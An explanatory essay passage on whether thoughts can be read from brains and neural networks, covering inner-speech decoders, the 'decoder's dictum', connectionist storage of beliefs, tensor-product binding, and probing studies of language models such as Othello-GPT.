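People sometimes think in words, and implanted electrodes can pick up some of them. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. All four had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or ALS. In one test, they imagined saying one of seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman, the decoder was right 72.6% of the time when she imagined the movements of speaking, and 97.9% when she tried to speak aloud. Inner speech generally produced a weaker version of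 the pattern for attempted speech. The two patterns also differed along a separate dimension that seems to reflect the intention to move.

Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences the researchers had given them. The decoder identified phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and a language model assembled them into words. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was between 14% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, it was between 26% and 54%.

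The most interesting tests did not ask participants to use inner speech. One woman memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions from a speech area while she was memorising them, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do this when she memorised a single arrow or a drawing of three lines. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. The language model could not have produced this pattern, because the researchers had restricted it to numbers and made it treat each one independently.

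Free thought was much harder to decode. When the team asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish it because they couldn't tell whether it represented what anyone had been thinking. Dennett's Rosetta Stone has the same problem. Jain notes that nobody can collect brain recordings paired with a person's spontaneous inner monologue, so researchers have to train decoders on other tasks, such as reading or repeating words on cue.

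Decoders without implants are improving too. *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. A decoder using the magnetic fields around the head got 29% of characters wrong on average, with 18% for the best participant and 47% for the worst. With EEG it got 65% wrong. But the volunteers were moving their fingers, and the recordings presumably contain the brain's commands for those movements.

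### Other brains and unwilling ones

If no two people share a mental language, as Schneider's view seems to imply, a decoder built for one person should fail on another. In the 2023 study, decoders used on people they weren't built for "performed barely above chance", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers use AI to decode words from brain scans*.

A year later, Tang and Huth (2024) found a way round this in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. They showed three people the same 70 minutes of silent films and learned to predict activity in one person's brain from activity in another's. They could then convert a new person's scans into a form that an existing decoder could use. On a new story, the decoded text matched the real words 8.3 standard deviations better than chance. The score was 9.2 when they used stories instead of films to align the brains,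 and 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. So people's brain responses to meaning are similar enough for a decoder trained on one person to work on another, though less precisely. Huth and Tang (2025) also found in the full study, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, that the method did not depend on any single brain region.

The person still has to lie in a scanner and watch the films, but may not realise that this lets others decode language from their brain activity.

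Participants in the 2023 study could also defeat the decoder. It could not reproduce the story they were hearing when they named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story. This is reassuring about privacy, and it is some evidence that the decoder depends on what people attend to and not just on the sound that reaches them, though any demanding task might disrupt the signal. For implants, Kunz and colleagues tested a lock designed to open only when the user thought of a keyword. In one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had thought of it 98.75% of the time.

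### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what brain activity represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. The best defence of the dictum is that neurons, like the units of an artificial network, can add up weighted inputs, and so can presumably extract whatever a linear readout can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear readouts are "greedy", meaning that they use any difference that helps to tell two conditions apart, whether or not the brain uses it.

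In the visual area V1, neurons that prefer lines at a particular angle are grouped in columns. A linear readout can be used to identify which way a striped pattern is tilted from an fMRI scan of someone viewing it. But a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns, and researchers still disagree about what the readout detects. It may depend on uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or the edges of the pattern. So successful decoding doesn't show how the brain represents the angle of a line, even though everyone agrees that it does represent it.

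Decoding can also suggest the wrong brain area. In one study, a decoder identified the direction of motion 86% of the time from V1 and 65% of the time from the area that includes MT, even though most neurons in the second area respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do. Decoding can fail even when an area does represent the information. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers could not decode this from fMRI scans of the same areas.

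A better test compares the decoder's output with what people do. If the brain uses the information, it should be harder to decode when someone makes a mistake. In a shape-recognition task, researchers could decode a shape's category from both early visual cortex and a later area called LOC. They could decode it from LOC only on trials where people answered correctly, but in early visual cortex it made no difference whether people were right.

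A more precise version uses the boundary that a linear readout draws between two categories, such as animals and inanimate objects. If the brain relies on something like this boundary, people should classify a picture quickly when its activity pattern lies far from the boundary and slowly when it lies close. Using this approach, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, quotes their conclusion that there is "a partial dissociation" between the information researchers can decode and the information that matters for behaviour.

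Ritchie and colleagues think even a correlation with behaviour isn't enough to show that the brain uses a signal, since the signal may merely accompany the one it does use. The locust could apparently do without its wing signals, which shows why researchers need to intervene. None of the sentence-decoding studies above tested whether changing a brain state changed the person's thoughts to match.

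### Representation as what a reader can recover

One way to rescue the dictum is to make it true by definition. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose that a neural state h represents a signal s, relative to a readout procedure π, exactly when

s = π(h)

A state misrepresents if the readout differs from the true value. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. The rope caused the brain state, so the mistake is hard to explain if a state's content is whatever caused it. On the readout account, the state represents a snake because the person reports one. The account also covers dreams, in which nothing in front of the dreamer causes the image.

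The definition is clear and useful, but it puts no limit on the readout π. In the rope example, the readout is the person's own report. For dreams, Onoo and colleagues also allow a decoder trained on waking brains. If the dreamer reports a dog and the decoder outputs a cat, the same state represents a dog relative to the report and a cat relative to the decoder.

In their experiments on artificial networks, they added so much noise to a vision network's activations that the correlation with the originals fell to about 0.3, yet they could still recover the original pictures from its lower and middle layers. They did this by searching for an image that would produce a matching activation, a search that the network itself does not perform. The result is good evidence about what information the activations carry and what a powerful decoder can use, but not about what the network uses.

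Heemskerk gives a more restrictive defence. He argues against the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that scientists choose, for convenience, which content to attribute. On her view, they could say that a neuron represents a face, or just two dots above a curved line. Heemskerk replies that what the system itself can discriminate and decode narrows the options. If the rest of a toad's brain can extract only "little black dot" from a signal, the signal does not represent flies, even if flies reliably cause it.

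His main example is a 2017 study of face recognition in monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They found two kinds of cell that perform the same calculation, a weighted sum of facial features. One kind responds mainly to shape, such as the position of the eyes, and the other to appearance, such as skin texture. We can't explain what each kind contributes without mentioning what it responds to. This is a convincing reply to Egan, but it doesn't support the decoder's dictum. Chang and Tsao could decode any face from about 200 cells, but Heemskerk accepts that further testing is needed to find out whether the monkey's brain does the same.

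The French neuroscientist Romain Brette has a more basic objection. He argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) that neural "codes" usually depend on facts that the experimenter knows but the neurons don't convey. Suppose a neuron fires faster when a sound comes from further to the right. An experimenter who always plays sounds at the same volume can read the direction from the firing rate. But if the neuron also responds to volume, a rate of 30 spikes a second could mean a quiet sound on the right or a louder one straight ahead. Brette also thinks that a code has meaning only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for, and that the brain doesn't have this knowledge.

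Looking at more than one neuron can answer the first point. Let L be the volume and d the direction, from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. If one neuron fires at a rate of L(1 + d) and another at L(1 − d), the difference between their rates, divided by their sum, is d at any volume. Rates of 30 and 10 give 0.5, and rates of 30 and 30 give 0. Heemskerk's approach suggests an answer to the second point. If later neurons combine the two rates in this way and turn the head towards the sound, the brain has a decoder and doesn't need a key. But researchers have to show that the brain does this. Brette's first point remains a fair warning about decoders trained and tested under the same conditions, for instance on people listening to podcasts.

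### Deciphering or matching

The sentence decoders capture real regularities in how brains respond to meaning, and these extend to stimuli that were not in the training data. Tang's decoders worked on new stories. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used data from 723 people and could decode words that were absent from the training set.

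Tang and Horikawa both matched brain activity to a space of meanings that a language model had learned from human writing. Neither identified a vocabulary or a grammar in the brain, so neither deciphered an inner language. Their approach would work just as well if people thought in pictures or maps, as long as similar thoughts produced similar activity. Horikawa describes his method as a translation, not as the recovery of the brain's own "language".

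Kunz and colleagues came closer to deciphering a code because they decoded phonemes, a small set of parts that combine into indefinitely many sentences. That is roughly what Dennett's first condition requires. But the sentences were in English, not Mentalese. At best, the implant detects what Dennett called judgments, and its output doesn't show whether the thinker believes them. If Sam the art critic silently rehearsed his praise before an exhibition, the decoder would output the same phonemes whether or not he meant it.

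## A small network that stores sixteen propositions

The sentence decoders worked without locating any part of the brain that stores a particular belief, and there may be no such part. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a neural network to show how a system could store facts without storing them separately. The network was small enough to examine completely.

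The network has 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. Its input is a row of 16 zeros and ones. The first eight stand for an animal: 11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats and 11110000 for fish. The last eight stand for something an animal might have.

| Property | Code | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 |
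| fleas | 00111111 | 6 |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 |
| eggs | 11001000 | 3 |

"Dogs have fur" is therefore 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on sixteen propositions, of which ten were true and six, such as "Fish have fleas", were false. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two new propositions, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

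Everything the network learned is in 73 numbers: 64 weights leading into the middle layer, four weights leading out of it, and five biases, which are fixed numbers that the units add to their totals. The researchers then trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no particular group of differences represented the new proposition.

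### No separate beliefs

We usually assume that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief can affect what someone does while another has no effect. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. There seems to be a fact about whether Clouseau inferred this from what he knew about the hotel, the train or both.

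Many earlier models of memory fit these assumptions. One kind gave each proposition its own node in a diagram, so a researcher could delete one proposition without affecting the rest. In the network, each answer depends on many weights, and each weight affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one proposition played a part in a particular answer. They add that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that a scientist could describe in terms of units and weights. They call this set of networks "chaotically disjunctive".

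They concluded that if human memory works like this network, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. They took no position on whether it does. If it does, mind readers would face something worse than an unbreakable code, because a scientist looking for Sam the art critic's belief about his son's paintings would be looking for something that did not exist.

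### One rule instead of sixteen facts

The table of codes makes it possible to say more about what such a network might learn. The codes for things that dogs and cats have contain four or six ones, while the codes for things that fish have contain two or three. Let n be the number of ones in the property's code, let F be 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats, and calculate

T = n + 4F

Every true proposition has a T from 4 to 7, and every false one has a T below 4 or above 7. T is 4 for "Dogs have fur", 6 for "Fish have gills" and 8 for "Fish have legs". The rule also gives the right answers for the two new propositions and for "Fish have eggs".

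A network can follow this rule with only two middle units. One switches on when T is at least 4 and the other when T is at least 8, and the output is "true" when the first is on and the second is off. The third input is 1 only for fish, so the units can get F from it. Training may have produced a different solution, but we can use this one to test the argument.

In this hand-built network, as in the trained one, no part is the belief that dogs have fur, because the same few weights produce every answer. Anyone can still read the network. It stores a rule that separates the fishy properties from the others, and all seventeen propositions follow from that rule. So a system can be legible without containing separate beliefs, as long as the reader does not require a list of sentences.

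The same kind of network can also store a proposition separately. Suppose we add a third middle unit that switches on only for the exact code of "Dogs have fur" and cancels the effect of the first unit. The network then classifies that proposition as false, and all its other outputs stay the same, much as Henry forgets only about his keys. A network that has to learn facts with no pattern, such as telephone numbers, might well need units like this.

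Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden system of separate storage in networks like theirs. They compare such a system to a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, though an expert could still erase that sentence alone. They thought critics had to show that such a system was likely, which was reasonable in 1990. But researchers have to examine a trained network to find out whether it stores facts separately, and the answer may differ from one fact to another.

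### Beliefs in use

Several critics suggested looking for beliefs in the network's activations instead of its weights. When the input is "Dogs have fur", the four middle units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages). Each proposition produces a different set of four values, so it has its own point in a four-dimensional space.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs outlast activations. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking about it today. They have believed thousands of other things over the same period, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

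The critics could then say that a long-standing belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern, much as solubility is a disposition that a sugar lump has even when there is no water nearby. On this view, the belief becomes a distinct state only when the person uses it. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the network's dispositions all depend on the same weights, so we can't say that one was at work and another was not. In Clouseau's case, nothing would correspond to the difference between reasoning from his belief about the hotel and reasoning from his belief about the train.

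This is true of their network, but it judges each proposition true or false in a single pass and never reasons from one to another. A network that worked out in stages that the butler was lying could pass through the pattern for "The train is out of service" without passing through the one for "The hotel is closed". An investigator could test whether the belief about the train contributed to the conclusion by changing its pattern partway through. If the conclusion changed, the belief would be a separate cause in the way common sense requires, even though it was not stored separately in the weights.

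Activations also help answer the complaint that networks storing the same fact have nothing in common. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed to NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. When researchers grouped its activations by similarity, the vowels fell into one large cluster and the consonants into another. Such groups can be distinct even if no unit stands for a vowel. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but similar clusters, so they do have something in common at this higher level of description.

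Frances Egan objects to the last step of the argument in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995). Tables and chairs don't appear in quantum physics, but it doesn't follow that there are none. Similarly, a theory of memory that includes only weights might leave out beliefs without showing that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for deciding whether a new theory eliminates the things an old one described or merely corrects the description, and they regard it as a judgement call.

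### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Ramsey and colleagues expected their argument to please Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who could treat it as a reason to reject networks instead of beliefs. Two years earlier, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) had attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network and not a processor of symbols. Fodor had also suggested one version of the argument to Ramsey and colleagues.

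They began from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that networks need not be systematic. Someone could build a network that can represent both thoughts, but could just as easily build one that can represent only the first. So the fact that a mind is a network does not explain why all the minds we know of are systematic, whereas a shared stock of inner words would.

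This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks contain no symbols with parts, they have not explained systematic thought. If the networks do contain such symbols, connectionists have only described the hardware that runs a language of thought, as an engineer might describe the transistors that run a word processor.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an inner language could also have a grammar that allows the symbol for John only at the beginning of a sentence. A mind using that language could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Parts and grammar therefore guarantee systematicity only if the grammar lets any name go in any suitable place, and a connectionist can make a similar assumption about networks. The second half raises a more interesting question, which is whether a state can have the structure of a sentence without having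 words as its parts.

### Dog bites man

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already worked out how this could happen. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he represents words as vectors and asks how a network could combine them.

Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 2) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1). The simplest way to combine them is to add them, which gives (4, 3) whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Adding a vector for "bites" doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it changes both sums by the same amount.

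Smolensky therefore gives each role a vector too. Let the biter's role be (1, 1) and the bitten's role be (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, we multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result, called a tensor product, is a grid of four numbers. Its first row comes from the word's first number and its second row from the word's second number. We then add the grids for the two words.

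| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as biter | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Man as bitten | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Dog bites man** | **4, −2** | **3, 1** |
| Man as biter | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Dog as bitten | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Man bites dog** | **4, 2** | **3, −1** |

The two sentences now have different grids. To find the biter in the first, we multiply each row by the biter's role and add up the results. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the sum of the squares of the role's numbers, gives (1, 2), or "dog". The same procedure with the bitten's role gives (6, 2), which becomes (3, 1), or "man".

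The procedure is exact here because the two roles are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives zero. Smolensky shows that a similar procedure works whenever no role is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers can keep only two roles apart, which is why the example leaves out "bites". With more roles, the words gradually begin to interfere with each other.

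The grid encodes the whole sentence, but none of its four numbers is a word or belongs to only one word. Fodor requires a symbol's parts to be literally present, so by his standard the grid does not contain "dog", although anyone who knows the roles can extract it.

Someone who does not know the roles can easily misread the grid. Suppose the vocabulary also includes "cat", with the vector (4, 3), and "mouse", with the vector (−2, 1). If the biter's role were (1, 0) and the bitten's (0, 1), "Cat bites mouse" would produce the same grid as "Dog bites man". To tell which proposition the grid stores, we have to know how the rest of the system reads it, just as we do with the bits that mean A in one computer code and Á in another.

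The roles are not hard to learn from examples. A linear readout finds the biter, and without noise, four suitably varied sentences would be enough to learn it. The same readout would then work for every other sentence of the same form. In this respect tensor products satisfy Dennett's demand for a generative grammar, although they have no separate inscriptions for an investigator to pick out.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such vectors have parts only "in an extended sense". They doubted that this sense could explain systematic thinking, since a mental process can respond only to parts that are actually there. The grids suggest an answer, because a network can swap the subject and object without extracting either word. Changing the sign of the second number in each row turns "Dog bites man" into "Man bites dog", and does the same for any other pair of words. David Chalmers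 trained a network to do something similar, turning coded active sentences directly into passive ones.

Whether this escapes the dilemma depends partly on how we define a language of thought. The philosopher Murat Aydede accepts that a sentence can have parts in Smolensky's way, but he thinks this is just another physical form a language of thought could take. If so, there are symbols, as Fodor claimed, but he was wrong about how they are built.

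### Roles in language models

Smolensky showed what a network could do, but not what trained networks do. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested networks that compress a whole sequence into one vector. For networks trained to reproduce strings of digits, the team could closely reconstruct the vectors by binding each digit to a role and adding up the results. But for four models trained on ordinary sentences, adding up word vectors worked nearly as well as using more elaborate roles.

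Modern language models have less need for tensor products because they keep a separate activation for each piece of the text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying which person lived in which place. They found that the models added matching tags to the activations for a person and that person's home. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models' answers changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the models used them. But the models attached the tags by addition, not multiplication, and the tags worked more like numbered labels than grammatical roles.

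Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that this kind of labelling becomes unreliable for items in the middle of a longer list. The nine models they studied compensated with two other methods, one of which finds a person through the thing paired with them. Joseph Denning and colleagues studied roles more directly in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025). Sentences with similar grammar produced similar activations, even if the person who acted in one was acted upon in the other. The researchers found little trace of these roles in the activations, but some attention heads, the components that move information between words, tracked them reliably.

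So language models can keep track of who did what, but they don't seem to use a single, tidy scheme like Smolensky's. A reader who examined only the activations might miss the roles, because some of the information lies in how the model connects one word to another.

### Does the brain have the hardware?

Piccinini thinks evidence about neurons can settle part of the dispute between Fodor and the connectionists. A conventional computer needs a finite set of digits in a definite order, and Fodor's version of the language of thought needs something similar. Neurons don't provide this. Although a neuron either fires or does not, its firing has no fixed time slots, and what matters is when and how often it fires, both of which vary by degrees. The brain also lacks a separate memory from which a processor can fetch any item it needs. The same connections store information, process it and change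 as the brain learns, which makes the brain more like the network of 73 numbers than like a conventional computer.

One could object that computers also build their digits out of smoothly varying voltages, and that large groups of neurons might do the same. Piccinini replies that computers can do this only with precise clocks, wiring and control systems, and that nobody has found anything comparable in the brain. This is a strong argument against taking the comparison with computers literally, but a weaker one against someone like Aydede, whose language of thought does not depend on that comparison.

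Piccinini's "nonclassical" language of thought does not need digital symbols. His evidence for it includes inner speech and the success of language models, which use continuously varying numbers and process language far better than the older symbolic programs did. But he does not think the brain must therefore use something like tensor products. He notes that many of the binding operations connectionists have proposed correspond to no known process in the brain.

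In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor whose design engineers understand completely. The methods did not reveal how the chip was organised, which gives some reason for caution about what neuroscientists have failed to find in the brain. Piccinini points out that another team had already worked out the chip's circuits using finer-grained methods, so a digital architecture need not stay hidden. But nobody has yet examined a whole human brain in that much detail.

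## Probes for grammar and for an Othello board

A common way to interpret a language model's activations is to train a probe, a small decoder that predicts one chosen property from them. To look for parts of speech, for example, researchers run a model on sentences that linguists have labelled and record the activation for each word. They leave the model unchanged and adjust the probe's weights until it gives the right label, such as "plural noun", for as many words as possible. The probe's score is the percentage of words it labels correctly in new sentences.

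By 2019, probes had scored well on many grammatical properties. Several studies soon gave reasons to doubt the conclusion that language models therefore rely on these properties to predict words. That conclusion applies the decoder's dictum to AI.

### Labels that only the probe can learn

A probe with enough labelled examples might learn the grammar itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task and defined

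selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for three probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One middle layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 units also learned nearly all the random labels, so it could have got most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe is much more selective, though it still learned 71% of the random labels, which is a lot for a decoder that people choose because it can compute so little.

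Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to represent parts of speech better. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

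*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the paper concludes that the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. If that is right, low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a great deal makes the message longer.

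Even so, researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. An activation's position alone predicts a good deal, so one control assigns the same random label to all activations from the same position. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable, but a network can encode a property without using it.

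### Information with nothing to do

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. With the simplest kind of network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network had trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

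Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already reflected how people use words in other texts. When the networks started from random vectors, the score fell to about 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. That score was the same whether or not the training sentences varied in tense.

Ravichander and colleagues showed this more cleanly with an artificial task. The network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it much more accurately than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. Apparently a network with spare capacity can carry information that doesn't help with its task.

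In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to test whether the model uses that property. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the direction it relied on from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property better than always guessing its most common value.

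The readout for French text shows how one such step works. With weights of (1, 2, 0), its total for the activation (0.2, 1.5, −0.7) was 3.2. Dividing 3.2 by 5, the sum of the squared weights, gives 0.64. Subtracting 0.64 times the weights from the activation leaves (−0.44, 0.22, −0.7), and the readout's total is now −0.44 + 0.44 = 0. The same procedure makes the total 0 for every text, so this readout can no longer be used to distinguish French from other text.

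Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly. As a comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
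| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries fairly well (always giving the more common answer would be right 59% of the time), but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the removal did, though six is too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. Still, phrase boundaries seem to be a clear case of a network not using information that a probe can find, and one such case is enough to show that this can happen.

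This holds only for the final activations, just before BERT chooses a word, where Elazar and colleagues removed the information. They suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. BERT could also see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. So BERT used this information very little, if at all.

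### A network that keeps track of a board

In the case of Othello, a network does use what the probes find. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. Each game was a list of moves such as "E3" and "D6", chosen at random from the legal ones. The data contained no mention of a board, discs or colours. In new games, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was almost as low (0.02%) when the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data by excluding one of the four opening moves,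 so the model had not simply memorised games.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a middle layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, but about 25% wrong on the untrained network. This comparison serves a similar purpose to a control task, since a probe powerful enough to compute the board state itself should have succeeded on the untrained network too.

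Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, the best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

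The reason is the same as in the cipher with a varying key. If one number in an activation is 1 for "mine" and another is 1 on black's turn, the disc is black when the numbers match and white when they differ. A linear probe can't detect whether they match, but it can detect which squares are empty. In the test games, about 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. The black-and-white probes scored about the same.

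The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can apply one set of rules to every move. If it used colours, it would also have to take account of whose turn it was. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that took information only from every second move, which is further evidence that the network separates the two players' moves.

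Given whose turn it is, both sets of labels describe the same boards, and the activations encode both. The choice of labels determined whether a simple decoder could succeed. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, a scientist who looked for "good" and "bad" in Sam the art critic's brain might find no simple pattern if Sam's brain sorted paintings into those he would defend and those he would not.

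### Turning over a disc inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the decoded board by changing it. Partway through the network's computation, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then let the network finish and compared its most probable next moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. Measured against the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

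They repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because these positions could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized which moves follow them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

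The network's moves changed in the way the rules of Othello require. This is much stronger evidence than a general drop in performance would have been, because it shows roughly what these activations contribute as well as that the network depends on them.

### A map or a list of statements?

The linear probes give 192 directions (64 squares × 3 states), one for each statement such as "D4 is mine" or "D4 is empty", and an experimenter can change one square without changing the others. This does not show that the inner board is a list of sentences, because we can also turn over one disc at a time on a wooden Othello board, which does not consist of sentences.

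Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts that the 192 directions have in common. They used Smolensky's tensor products, with squares as the roles and the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the fillers. Their probe learned a vector for each square and a vector for each label. It decoded the board with 99% accuracy, and replacing one label with another inside the network changed the predicted moves as expected. The square vectors also formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns appeared in order.

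This makes the inner board look more structured than a list of unrelated statements, but sharing parts makes the probe only modestly smaller. It has 56,582 adjustable numbers and the linear probes have 98,304, but a third of the linear probes' numbers are redundant. A probe that already measures how strongly an activation favours "mine" over "empty" and "yours" over "empty" doesn't need another direction to compare "mine" with "yours". Without the redundant numbers, the linear probes have 65,536, so the probe with shared parts is only about 14% smaller.

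The copy theory would lead us to expect the ordered rows and columns, but it also requires the system to use the resemblance. The interventions changed what was on a square and not where the square was, so they don't test this. Li and colleagues had also found a rough, jumbled grid in the weights of probes trained on an untrained network, so some of the pattern may come from the games themselves.

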